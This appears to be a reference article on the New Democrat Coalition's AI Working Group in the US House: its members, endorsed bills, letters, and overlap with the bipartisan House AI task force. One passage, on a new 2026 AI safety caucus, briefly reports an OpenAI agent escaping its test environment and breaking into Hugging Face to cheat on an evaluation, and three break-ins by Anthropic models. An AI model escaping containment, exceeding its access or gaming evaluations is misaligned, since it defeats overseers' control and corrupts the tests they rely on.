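# The New Democrat Coalition's Artificial Intelligence Working Group

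## What the working group was and who ran it

The New Democrat Coalition's Artificial Intelligence Working Group consisted of about two dozen Democrats in the US House of Representatives who worked on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. The coalition, which is the caucus of center-left House Democrats, set up the working group in August 2023 under Derek Kilmer, a congressman from Washington State. In February 2025 the coalition moved this work to an AI task force inside its new Innovation and Technology Working Group, with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina as chair.

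Republicans held the House throughout this period. The New Dems working on AI lacked power because their party was in the minority and their caucus had no formal role in making law.

### What a caucus can and cannot do

A caucus of this kind is a voluntary association of legislators. The Congressional Research Service, in *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (2023), counted 820 across the House and Senate in the Congress of 2021–2022, up from 5 half a century earlier. It also noted the complaint that each group matters less now that there are so many. A House caucus that registers with the chamber gets an internal mailbox and some help from its members' own staff, but it gets no office space and may not accept money, goods or services from outside.

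Some large caucuses can pool part of their members' office budgets to pay a shared staff. Even these caucuses have "no statutory, legislative or oversight authority", according to the Committee on House Administration's *Eligible Congressional Member Organizations' Handbook* (2023).

A working group is a subset of a caucus that meets on one subject, and it has no more authority than the caucus does. In March 2023, the New Democrat Coalition (2023) said the job of its policy task forces included holding meetings and roundtables with experts and administration officials, endorsing bills, recommending executive action, seeking Republican partners, and advising members on what to say in public. A group like this can also write letters to agencies or congressional leaders. An endorsement is a public statement that the caucus supports a bill; it has no legal effect and binds no member's vote. At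 a roundtable, unlike a hearing, nobody has to attend and nobody testifies under oath.

Committees do the formal work. A member introduces a bill, and the Speaker refers it to the committees with jurisdiction over its subject. A committee may then hold hearings, amend the text in a session called a markup, and vote to send it to the full House. Most bills never get that far. Those that pass the House must also pass the Senate in identical wording before they go to the president. The majority party supplies every committee chair and controls what reaches the floor, so a minority member with a bill needs a Republican willing to support it or a larger bill to attach it to.

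Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end of it dies. The sponsor can introduce it again in the next Congress, but the process starts over. The 118th Congress, in which the working group operated, ran from January 2023 to January 2025, so a bill that the group endorsed during 2024 had only months left to become law. The 119th runs to January 2027. The 120th convenes that month, and its members are already discussing how to handle AI safety, as Newsweek reported in *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

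### The launch in August 2023

The coalition held its first roundtable on AI in 2019, before the chatbot boom, when Kilmer was its chair. Its members, then numbering 91, had elected him in November 2018, according to Roll Call's *New Democrat Coalition Elects Derek Kilmer as New Chairman* (2018). The coalition did not form a standing body on AI for some time. In March 2023 Kilmer, by then vice chair for policy, helped unveil nine task forces for the new Congress, on subjects from trade to the farm bill, but none dealt with AI.

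Five months later, Kilmer added a working group on artificial intelligence and chaired it himself. The New Democrat Coalition set out the group's purpose on August 15 in *New Dems Announce First Ever Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2023). Kilmer wanted "a regulatory framework that both encourages growth while guarding against potential risks". The group would study how people use AI, weigh the benefits and drawbacks, and propose policies to make the United States a leader in both innovation and safety. It would work with the Biden administration and members of both parties in the House and Senate.

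Hardly anyone in Congress in 2023 would have objected to these aims, but they don't settle the hard questions, such as which companies a law should cover or what it should require of them. Kilmer was more specific on television the same day. In the interview that the coalition reprinted as *New Dem Vice Chair for Policy Talks to CNBC* (2023), he spoke of AI-generated disinformation and the misuse of advanced models. CNBC's reporter added that Kilmer planned to reintroduce a bill requiring the Department of Homeland Security to report on deepfakes (realistic but fabricated video), and that the group would look at workers who might lose their jobs to AI.

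Don Beyer of Virginia, one of the vice chairs, told Fox News that his interests included safety, transparency, civil rights and suicide prevention. Seth Moulton of Massachusetts, another member and a Marine veteran, called for "a Geneva Convention for AI in warfare". He thought Congress could never stay ahead of the technology and should focus on its most dangerous uses.

AI legislation had poor prospects in the House at the time. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had already started a bipartisan group to write AI regulation, but the Republican Speaker of the House, Kevin McCarthy, told Fox News in April 2023 that Congress should gather information before it drafted anything. McCarthy had organized learning sessions for members with the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. A Democratic working group could not make the Speaker hold a debate on legislation, but it could help its own members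 prepare for a later one.

### The members

Kilmer had five vice chairs: Beyer, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, Sara Jacobs of California, Susie Lee of Nevada and Haley Stevens of Michigan. The coalition listed 17 other members at the launch, for a total of 23. A coalition release from September 2023 gives the total as 24, so one more member probably joined in the first weeks. The coalition had nearly 100 members at the time, so roughly a quarter of them had joined the group.

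Their committee seats mattered more than their titles in the group, because members can change bills in committee. Stevens, Jackson and Foushee sat on the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, which oversees federal research and technical standards. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts sat on Energy and Commerce, the main committee for regulating technology companies. Jacobs and Moulton were on Armed Services. Kilmer was on Appropriations, which decides what agencies can spend. Jim Himes of Connecticut was the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, and Joe Morelle of New York was the senior Democrat on House Administration, which writes the rules for caucuses.

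The group was also well connected within the coalition. Himes had chaired the coalition before Kilmer, and Suzan DelBene of Washington had chaired it until the end of 2022. A fourth member, Nikki Budzinski of Illinois, was in her first term and represented the freshmen in the coalition's leadership (2022). She will become the coalition's chair in January 2027.

### The reorganization of February 2025

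The coalition changed its leaders after the November 2024 election. Its chair, Annie Kuster of New Hampshire, had not run for re-election to Congress, and members chose Brad Schneider of Illinois to succeed her, 59 votes to 48, according to the Washington Examiner's *New Democrat Coalition elects Rep. Brad Schneider as new chair* (2024). Budzinski succeeded Kilmer as vice chair for policy (2024).

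On February 26, 2025, Schneider and Budzinski presented a new structure. The New Democrat Coalition, in *New Dems Lay Out Vision & Policy Platform for 119th Congress* (2025), divided its work among nine working groups, each with smaller task forces under it. In 2023, the task forces had been the top level. AI went to the Innovation and Technology Working Group, chaired by Sam Liccardo, a former mayor of San Jose who had entered Congress the month before. The group began with two task forces, one on AI under Foushee and one on digital assets such as cryptocurrency under Brittany Pettersen of Colorado. Both women had belonged to Kilmer's group.

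AI had previously had its own group, led by an elected officer of the coalition with five vice chairs, and it now made up half of Liccardo's portfolio. This change is weak evidence that AI had become a lower priority, because the coalition handled almost every subject this way, including taxes, housing and defense, which also became task forces. It also put AI first among the technologies it assigned to Liccardo's group. That July, the coalition published its Innovation Agenda, a technology platform with a chapter on AI.

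Under the new structure, several members of Kilmer's old group led other parts of the coalition. Beyer led the task force on trade and tariffs, Chrissy Houlahan of Pennsylvania the working group on economic growth, and Kim Schrier of Washington the one on rural affairs. The February announcement named only the chair of the AI task force, whereas the 2023 launch had included a full list of members. The coalition now had 110 members.

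### What became of the 2023 group

Four of the 23 had left the House by the time of the reorganization. Kilmer did not run for reelection in 2024. Jackson was elected attorney general of North Carolina, and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan won a Senate seat. Yadira Caraveo of Colorado lost her seat to Republican Gabe Evans. The group lost its chair and one of its five vice chairs in one election cycle.

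Several who stayed rose to leadership positions. Lee and Trahan joined the House Democratic leadership, Lee as the representative of members from competitive districts, as the coalition noted in *New Dems Congratulate House Democratic Leadership Following Caucus Elections*. Schneider appointed Stevens vice chair at large of the coalition (2024), though by November 2026 the coalition's *Members* page no longer listed her among its leaders. Jeremy Moss, another New Dem, takes over her House seat in January.

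Beyer has stayed closest to the subject. In September 2026 he and Trahan led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, which her office announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). On November 19 he became one of three co-chairs of a new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), from Whitesides' office, describes it as the first caucus in Congress devoted to AI safety. The immediate reason for the launch was a series of security incidents. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models.

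The new caucus plans to draft bills, endorse existing bipartisan ones, and bring in developers and officials to brief members when something goes wrong. It has no more formal power than the working group had, but its remit is narrower, centered on the gravest risks, and it includes Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven Republicans among the 26 founding members and called the number notable, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Foushee, Himes, Jacobs and Trahan, all from Kilmer's group, are founding members, and so is Liccardo. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, the Republican and the Democrat who led the House's bipartisan AI task force in 2024, are also founding members. Much of the AI work that New Dems once did among themselves may now move to this caucus, where they can find Republican sponsors for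 their bills.

### The coalition in 2027

The coalition's membership page listed 114 people in November 2026. After that month's election, the coalition admitted 40 members-elect, bringing its total for the 120th Congress to 142, more than half of all House Democrats, according to the New Democrat Coalition's *New Dems Welcome 40 New Members, Coalition Grows to Record 142 Members* (2026). One of the 40, Manny Rutinel, won Caraveo's old district.

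Members then elected Budzinski as chair, the St. Louis American reported in *Budzinski elected chair of House Democratic coalition* (2026). Only current and former vice chairs may run for the post, as NOTUS explained in *Rep. Nikki Budzinski Announces a Bid to Chair the New Democrat Coalition*, so the policy job she took over from Kilmer made her eligible. She has some background in government technology. In the 119th Congress she became the top Democrat on the Veterans' Affairs subcommittee that oversees the modernization of the department's computer systems.

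The larger change is that Democrats won the House majority. In November they nominated Jeffries for Speaker, as PBS News reported in *Democrats nominate Hakeem Jeffries to become House speaker, a historic first* (2026). New Dems who spent four years endorsing AI bills from the minority will be able to chair committees and schedule markups, though the caucus itself still gains no authority.

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the coalition had appointed anyone to lead its AI work under Budzinski. No appointment was due yet, since the coalition had announced its policy groups in March 2023 and late February 2025, some weeks after each new Congress began.

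## The bills and letters the group backed in 2023 and 2024

In May 2024, the New Democrat Coalition published *Artificial Intelligence Bill Endorsements*, which lists ten bills the working group endorsed and states the group's two objectives. The first was "to better understand the policy landscape", and the second was to promote laws and programs, some quick and some slower to take effect, that would put the United States ahead of other countries in both developing AI and making it safe. The coalition does not appear to have issued a separate statement of AI principles in 2023 or 2024, so this text is the nearest equivalent.

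The group argued that AI could improve the economy but also put jobs, privacy and democracy at risk. In the New Democrat Coalition's announcement, *New Dem Artificial Intelligence Working Group Endorses Legislation to Ensure Responsible Development*, Kilmer stressed that Congress should educate and prepare workers and consumers, and he called the ten bills "only the first steps". He did not rank the risks or explain what Congress should do when growth and safety conflict.

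### Meetings with experts

The group pursued its first objective by meeting experts every month to discuss topics including disinformation, AI governance, effects on workers, consumer safety and data privacy. Members wanted candid talk about specific subjects and used the sessions to work out where a new law would help.

The coalition published accounts of a few of these events. One of them, *New Dem Artificial Intelligence Working Group Holds Roundtable with Carnegie Mellon University* (2023), describes a September 27, 2023 session where the group heard from faculty of the university's Block Center for Technology and Society. Kilmer and Susie Lee said afterwards that members had discussed possible disruption to the workforce, democracy and national security, but they named no proposal that came out of the session.

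In July 2024 Haley Stevens took three other New Dems, including Sara Jacobs, to the Maryland campus of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards and voluntary guidance on AI. They asked its experts about AI infrastructure, regulation, and uses in manufacturing and medicine. Stevens said the visit produced "some great ideas" about how Congress, agencies and industry could work together, but the coalition's account, *New Dems Visit National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2024), doesn't include any of them. Meetings like these probably taught members something, but it is hard to trace any particular bill to them.

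### The letter on deceptive media

On November 8, 2023, a year before the presidential election, Kilmer and 29 other New Dems wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney, Inflection AI, Adobe, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, TikTok, Snap and X about synthetic media, which are realistic images, audio or video generated or altered, often with AI. The New Democrat Coalition (2023) cited a Department of Homeland Security warning that a deepfake released close to voting day could swing an election or cause unrest.

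The signers asked AI developers how they identified and labeled deceptive content made with their tools, whether they punished users who broke the labeling rules, and what they did to track such content once it had spread to social media. They asked social media platforms how often deceptive media appeared, how many people saw it, who shared it, and how much of it came from generative AI. The signers requested answers by December 8, but the companies had no legal duty to reply.

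At least some companies answered the letter. In July 2024 the coalition said it had spent several months reviewing the responses and that they had informed the group's approach. It did not say which companies had answered or what they had told it, so outsiders cannot judge how much the letter achieved. The ban on deceptive election media that the group endorsed six months later fits the concerns in the letter, but senators had introduced their version of that bill in September 2023, before Kilmer sent the letter.

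The letter focused on elections and public debate and included no specific question about sexual deepfakes. On the day it was sent, Sam Gregory of the human rights organization WITNESS told a House committee that people were already using sexual deepfakes against private citizens and public figures, particularly women. The trade publication MeriTalk reported his testimony together with the letter.

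### The letter on the workforce

The group's other letter went to an ally. On March 26, 2024, Stevens and Kilmer wrote to Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, in support of the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed the previous October. The New Democrat Coalition (2024) printed it with 40 signatures. (Nextgov's *Lawmakers seek details on Biden administration’s AI workforce efforts* (2024) gave the total as 38, apparently leaving out the two leaders.)

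The signers wanted the administration to build up the government's AI staff, retrain workers whose jobs would change, and bring a wider range of people into the field. They argued that agencies could not attract and keep skilled people without full funding. On retraining, they cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI would affect about 40 percent of jobs worldwide and nearly 60 percent in advanced economies. The estimate covers jobs exposed to AI, a much larger category than jobs lost to it. They also pointed to reports of unfair outcomes from AI in lending, policing and hiring.

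They asked which roles the government most needed to fill in its AI hiring drive, how the Labor Department would get advice to small employers, and how the White House would involve unions and the National Labor Relations Board. They also asked about rural areas and colleges that serve minority students.

No reply from Prabhakar's office is known. Any effect the letter had was short-lived, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

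### The ten endorsed bills

New Dems led every bill on the May 2024 list, and each bill had at least one Republican supporter. The table gives the coalition's own count of supporters at the time. These figures seem to include the sponsor, because the coalition lists one Democrat and one Republican for Kilmer's election bill, and Kilmer was the Democrat.

| Bill | New Dem sponsor | Democrats / Republicans | Main provision |
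|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 3369, AI Accountability Act | Josh Harder (California) | 2 / 1 | Study of how to check that AI systems are trustworthy |
| H.R. 4498, Jobs of the Future Act | Darren Soto (Florida), Lisa Blunt Rochester (Delaware) | 2 / 3 | Report on AI's growth and its effect on American workers |
| H.R. 5808, Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act | Brittany Pettersen (Colorado) | 2 / 4 | Task force to report on AI in financial services |
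| H.R. 8309, Global Internet Freedom Act | Sara Jacobs (California) | 1 / 1 | Coverage of internet freedom in the State Department's yearly human rights reports |
| H.R. 8353, Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act | Chrissy Houlahan (Pennsylvania) | 5 / 2 | Voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices |
| H.R. 4755, Privacy Enhancing Technologies Research Act | Haley Stevens (Michigan) | 1 / 1 | Research and training in technology that protects personal data |
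| H.R. 5077, CREATE AI Act | Don Beyer (Virginia) | 47 / 8 | Shared national computing resource for AI research |
| H.R. 6791, AI Literacy Act | Lisa Blunt Rochester (Delaware) | 2 / 2 | AI literacy as part of federal support for digital skills |
| H.R. 7123, QUIET Act | Eric Sorensen (Illinois) | 5 / 3 | Disclosure of AI in robocalls and robotexts, with higher penalties for fraud |
| H.R. 8384, Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Derek Kilmer (Washington) | 1 / 1 | Ban on deceptive AI media about federal candidates |

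None of the ten became law in the 118th Congress. At least three won a committee's approval, and one of those passed the House.

Half of the bills order a study, a report or guidelines. Of these, Harder's is the most relevant to AI safety. It would have required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to study how to provide assurance that an AI system is trustworthy and what information the people affected by such systems should get. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 50–0 on July 27, 2023, according to LegiScan's *US HB3369* (2023), nearly three weeks before the coalition announced its working group. The bill never got a floor vote. Harder reintroduced it in February 2025 as H.R. 1694 with one cosponsor, a Democrat, and LegisLetter's *AI Accountability Act* (2025) still listed it in committee in mid-2026.

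Pettersen's bill would set up a task force to study how AI could benefit banks and how criminals could use it to get into customers' accounts. Despite its title, it would not prohibit any scams. She reintroduced it in February 2025 as H.R. 1734, with supporters as far apart politically as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the Nebraska Republican Mike Flood, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act* (2025) shows. Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill that June. The House bill had not left committee by mid-2026, according to LegisLetter's *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act* (2025).

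Houlahan's bill went to the House Administration Committee on May 10, 2024. LegiScan's *US HB8353* (2024) lists no later action, although a Senate committee approved a similar bill within days. Jacobs's bill is barely about AI, and the coalition's own summary of it does not mention AI.

Stevens's privacy bill got furthest. It would fund research into techniques that let organizations use and share data with less risk to the people the data describes. The Congressional Record's *Privacy Enhancing Technology Research Act* (2024) shows that Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman of the Science Committee, brought the bill to the floor under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The House passed it 354–36 on April 29, 2024. The Senate sent it to committee the next day, and LegiScan's *US HB4755* lists no later action. The group endorsed the bill about a month after the House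 passed it. The Hill's *New Democrat Coalition backs slate of AI bills* reported at the time of the endorsements that neither chamber had passed any AI bills, which is correct only if Stevens's bill counts as a privacy bill rather than an AI bill.

Blunt Rochester's literacy bill would have opened an existing federal grant program to AI courses in schools, colleges and community organizations. She moved to the Senate in January 2025, so any new House version of the bill would need a different sponsor.

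Only the bills from Sorensen and Kilmer would have imposed duties on anyone outside government. Sorensen's would require people who make automated calls or send automated texts to disclose when they use AI to imitate a human, with heavier penalties for using it to impersonate someone in order to defraud. He reintroduced it in February 2025 as H.R. 1027, and a House subcommittee included it in a hearing on robocalls in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Eric Sorensen's *Sorensen's Bipartisan Bill to Fight Robocall Scams Clears Key Step* (2026) presents the hearing as progress, but the progress was modest because the subcommittee had yet to vote on the bill.

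### The CREATE AI Act

Most university researchers cannot afford the computing power and data that large AI companies use. The CREATE AI Act would give them access to more of both through a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, run under the National Science Foundation. Researchers, teachers and students could use its computers, datasets, training materials and facilities for testing AI systems. Axios (2024) reported that a pilot version, planned to last two years, opened in January 2024. The bill would make the program permanent.

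A program office and a steering committee would oversee the outside organization that operates the resource. According to PolicyRisk (2025), the 2025 version of the bill would let the program office set fees that vary by type of user but require it to offer a free tier. Employees of certain foreign governments could not use the resource.

The 2023 bill's weak point is its funding. The American Action Forum's *AI Legislation Tracker* notes that the bill made no direct appropriation. Passing it would create the program, but Congress would have to fund the free tier separately. With little computing power, the program would not change much for the people it is supposed to help.

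The coalition listed Beyer as the Create AI Act's New Dem sponsor, though Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, formally introduced the bill in July 2023. It had far more support than anything else the group endorsed, and that support kept growing. By the end of the Congress it had 56 Democratic and 12 Republican cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google and IBM among the bill's endorsers. Companies had little reason to object, because the bill helps researchers and requires nothing of AI developers.

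The Senate Commerce Committee approved its version in July 2024. The House Science Committee followed on September 11. *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) describes that session. Neither chamber held a final vote before the Congress ended.

The bill returned in March 2025 as H.R. 2385, this time with a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and with Beyer as a cosponsor. At least eight members of Kilmer's old group signed on. Although its sponsor was in the majority party, the bill did not get a markup for fifteen months. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on June 25, 2026, after adopting an amendment from Valerie Foushee to make the program's resources work with one another. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) showed no further action by late summer. The bill will die again unless both chambers pass it before the 119th Congress ends in January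 2027.

### The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act

Kilmer's bill, the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), was the most forceful of the ten. It would ban anyone from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money.

Content counts as deceptive if it is a product of AI that looks or sounds authentic and would mislead a reasonable person in one of two ways. It must either give them a fundamentally different impression than the unaltered original would, or make them believe that someone said or did something they did not. An AI-generated recording of a candidate confessing to a crime they never confessed to would qualify, but a convincing recording by a human impersonator would not, nor would a real clip that a campaign had misleadingly edited by hand.

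The coalition described the bill as a rule for political advertisements and certain issue ads, but the text covers any person and any form of distribution. The bill could therefore apply to a private citizen who posts a fake video to sway voters, even if they don't pay for an ad.

Candidates could sue for damages and ask a court to stop the distribution. Courts would have to give these requests priority over other cases. A violation would also automatically count as defamation in a defamation suit. But the candidate would have to prove the violation by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. A court could order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees.

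Republicans objected on free-speech grounds when the Senate Rules Committee took up its version on May 15, 2024, the day after Kilmer introduced his. According to Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections*, Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, raised concerns like those her party had expressed about earlier efforts against political disinformation, which it said violated speech rights and gave regulators too much power.

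The bill exempts satire and parody. It also lets broadcasters and publications show a fake in their news coverage if they make clear to the audience that it is or may be fake. According to The Verge Today's *Senate rules committee ai election safeguards bills*, Amy Klobuchar, the Senate sponsor, said a separate bill on disclaimers would at least let voters know when a satirical ad was AI-generated.

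These protections answer much of the objection but not all of it. They would help a satirist win in court, but a candidate could still sue in the last weeks of a campaign, when even a short delay can make a joke useless. The high standard of proof and the risk of paying the other side's fees would discourage weak suits, though how well they would do so is a guess until someone tries it.

The committee voted 9–2 to approve the Senate bill, whose Republican cosponsors included Josh Hawley and Susan Collins, but the full Senate did not vote on it. The ban was not in place for the 2024 election, and Kilmer's bill died on January 3, 2025, after the House Administration Committee took no action on it (BillTrack50, 2024).

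Klobuchar reintroduced her version in March 2025. Kilmer had left Congress by then, and Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House bill in September 2025 as H.R. 5272. Both bills were still in committee in mid-2026, according to LegisLetter's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) for the Senate bill and PolicyRisk's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* for the House bill.

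### What the bills leave out

The endorsements and letters cover workers, elections and access to research fairly well. Kilmer named the misuse of advanced models as a worry on the day he launched the group, but none of the ten bills would have required the companies building the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, keep them secure, or report accidents. Harder's bill, which came closest, would have ordered a study of how to hold AI systems accountable.

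The group's selection criteria explain part of this. It endorsed only bills that a New Dem led and at least one Republican supported, and four of the ten had exactly one Republican supporter. These criteria favor studies and research programs, which impose few requirements. The list is therefore better evidence of which bills New Dems could get a Republican to support in 2024 than of what they thought mattered most. The group also described the list as its first, and a later one might have gone further.

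By 2026 some Republicans were willing to go further too. That July, members of both parties introduced a House bill that would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

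## What the group contributed to the House AI task force

On February 20, 2024, six months after Kilmer's group formed, Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries announced the House's Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, with 24 members, half from each party. Five of the Democrats also belonged to the working group. This overlap is the best reason to think that the New Dems' work contributed to the task force, but the other evidence is thin.

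### The House task force and its report

Jay Obernolte chaired the House task force and Ted Lieu co-chaired it. Johnson and Jeffries each appointed twelve members, including Obernolte and Lieu. According to the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024), they chose people with expertise in AI who represented the committees with a stake in it. The task force was to consult those committees and produce a report with guiding principles, recommendations and "bipartisan policy proposals". As GZERO Media noted in *House launches bipartisan AI task force*, it would not write legislation, so it had no more power over a bill than Kilmer's group did. But both parties' leaders backed it, and its Republican members could take its ideas back to committees their party ran.

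The House task force still had the same 24 members when it delivered its report on December 17, 2024. By then the leaders were describing the report's contents a little more cautiously. The Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024) mentions principles and recommendations but not policy proposals. Lieu called the report "only the first step" and admitted that the members did not know what they didn't know.

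The report has 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters and 253 pages, according to Iyer and Hendrix's *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024). *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) gives 273 pages, probably because that count includes the front matter. Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* gives 85 recommendations.

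Some chapters cover sectors of the economy, such as farming, health care, finance and small business. Others cover problems that affect many sectors, including privacy, civil rights, copyright, energy use and whether federal law should override state law. There are also chapters on government use of AI, national security, research and education.

The first guiding principle on Steptoe's list is identifying "AI issue novelty", which means asking whether AI has created a new problem or only made an old one more visible. If the problem is old, existing law may already cover it. The report also recommended that Congress promote innovation, protect people from harm and help the government use AI well. It called for leaving regulation to the agencies that already oversee each industry, moving in small steps, and keeping people at the center of policy.

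Much of this resembles the working group's stated aim of leading the world in "AI innovation and safety", but that is little evidence of the group's influence. Johnson and Jeffries had both paired innovation with guardrails when they announced the House task force, and by 2024 nearly everyone in Congress talked about AI this way.

### Who sat on both

Five people appear on both the New Democrat Coalition's August 2023 list of the working group's founding members and the House task force's list: Don Beyer, Valerie Foushee, Sara Jacobs, Brittany Pettersen and Haley Stevens. Beyer, Jacobs and Stevens were vice chairs of the working group. Kilmer and his other two vice chairs, Jeff Jackson and Susie Lee, were not on the House task force.

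The working group and the task force could have had six members in common, because the extra member that the New Democrat Coalition (2023) counted in September 2023 could have been another of Jeffries' appointees.

Five of Jeffries's twelve picks belonged to Kilmer's group, which is a lot for a group its size. There were a little over 210 House Democrats at the time, and about one in nine were members. If Jeffries had chosen twelve at random, he would probably have picked one or two of them.

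However, he wanted people who knew about AI and sat on relevant committees, and such people were also likely to join a working group on AI. The Office of Valerie Foushee's *Three Democratic Science Committee Members Tapped for Bipartisan AI Taskforce* (2024) presented her appointment as a matter of committee membership. Three of the twelve Democrats came from the Science Committee, including Foushee and Stevens. Beyer and Stevens had also been working on AI bills in July 2023, before Kilmer's group existed. Membership in the group may have helped their chances, but all three were strong candidates without it.

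Once appointed, the five could still have brought the group's ideas to the House task force. Four of them, Beyer, Jacobs, Pettersen and Stevens, had a personal reason to do so because each was the New Dem sponsor of a bill that the group endorsed in May 2024. These four made up a third of the task force's Democrats, enough to get a proposal heard, but only a sixth of its total membership. A report that both parties could sign needed Republican agreement.

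### The bills and the recommendations

If the group shaped the report, the bills it endorsed should resemble the report's recommendations. The table compares the bills and recommendations on five subjects that both covered.

| Subject | Endorsed bill | What the House task force recommended | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | CREATE AI Act | Better access to the resources that people need to learn and work with AI | In part |
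| AI literacy | AI Literacy Act | Promotion of AI literacy across the country | Yes |
| Workforce | Jobs of the Future Act | A fuller picture of the AI workforce, and attention to how AI interacts with labor law | In part |
| Privacy technology | Privacy Enhancing Technologies Research Act | Ways to give access to data while protecting privacy | Yes, in aim |
| Synthetic media | Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Several methods of authenticating content, and help for victims of fake intimate images | Subject only |

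The report and the bills match most closely on literacy and privacy technology. The two bodies had much the same goals there, but only the bills proposed particular ways to reach them. A member of Congress could therefore accept the report's recommendation on literacy without wanting to amend the grant program that Lisa Blunt Rochester's bill would have changed.

The New Democrat Coalition described a bill that would have the Labor Department and the National Science Foundation report on how AI's growth would affect American workers. The House task force was at least as interested in whether the country would have enough people to build and operate AI systems. The bill would be more useful to someone worried about layoffs.

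The working group and the task force differed most on synthetic media. The group's letter to technology companies and two of the bills it endorsed were about elections. None of the 15 chapters in the task force's report is about elections, and the task force did not recommend banning deceptive media about candidates. The report's chapter on authenticating content gave more attention to sexual deepfakes, about which the group had asked nothing specific in its letter.

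This difference is more informative than the matches. Plenty of people in Congress wanted more AI literacy, so its appearance in both places is weak evidence of influence. A ban on deceptive election media would have been much better evidence, because fewer people supported one and the group's chair was its House sponsor. New Dems on the House task force may have tried to get such a ban into the report and failed because Republicans refused. Republican senators had objected to a similar bill that May.

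The matches are also weaker evidence because the group endorsed these bills but mostly did not originate them. Four of the ten came from New Dems who were not on its founding list: one from Josh Harder, one from Eric Sorensen, and two from Blunt Rochester, one of which she led with Darren Soto. At least four, including the CREATE AI Act, were older than the group. If the House task force borrowed from one of these bills, the credit would belong first to its sponsor.

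### What the people involved said

When the group launched in August 2023, Fox News reported that Kilmer thought his group could lay the groundwork for a regulatory framework in the House. Beyer expected the group to be "a constructive setting for progress" and said he was already discussing legislation with members of both parties.

Johnson, Jeffries, Obernolte and Lieu, who ran the House task force, all made statements when its report was released, but none mentioned the working group or its bills. Lieu attributed the report to conversations with experts, research, and analysis among the members, and he thanked the staff. Jeffries's office also noted that the task force had consulted the committees.

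This silence is only weak evidence that the group did not contribute. Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) noted that Obernolte and Johnson were presenting a bipartisan document a month before their party took full control of Congress and the White House. They had no reason to publicize any help from a Democratic caucus in writing it.

Kilmer had more reason to mention a connection to the House task force. When his group endorsed ten bills, three of his five vice chairs had been on the task force for about three months, and he could have said that they would bring the bills to it. In his statement in the New Democrat Coalition's *New Dem Artificial Intelligence Working Group Endorses Legislation*, Kilmer says that New Dems will keep working to make the country a leader in AI, but he does not mention the task force. The document listing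 the bills doesn't mention it either.

### Other explanations for the matches

The two bodies could easily have reached similar conclusions on their own, because they learned from some of the same people. Stevens and Jacobs met AI experts at NIST on the July 2024 visit that the New Democrat Coalition described, and the House task force also heard from a NIST official. Both women could have picked up an idea in either setting, and probably neither could now say which.

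House committees were also working on these subjects. The Energy and Commerce Committee had unanimously approved Harder's accountability study before Kilmer's group existed. The Financial Services Committee started its own bipartisan AI group in January 2024, led on the Republican side by French Hill, who joined the House task force the following month. The Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act three months before the report came out. Since the task force was supposed to consult committees, it would have come across these ideas even without the New Dems.

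The endorsed bills also had Republican supporters from the start, because the group required it. At least two members of the House task force backed the CREATE AI Act without belonging to Kilmer's group. Obernolte, the task force's chairman, was an early supporter, and Anna Eshoo was the bill's formal sponsor.

The evidence suggests that the overlap between the group's ideas and the task force's report more likely came from common sources than from the group's influence. The same members, committees and experts were producing ideas for both bodies, and the group's more distinctive proposals on elections do not appear in the report. The group probably helped in a smaller way by giving five members of the House task force half a year of expert briefings before they started. This would have made them better prepared without visibly affecting any particular recommendation. An early draft of the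 report, or an account from someone on the staff, could still show that the group did more.

### After the report

The report bound nobody. Committees in the new Congress could take up its recommendations or ignore them, and Republicans decided which.

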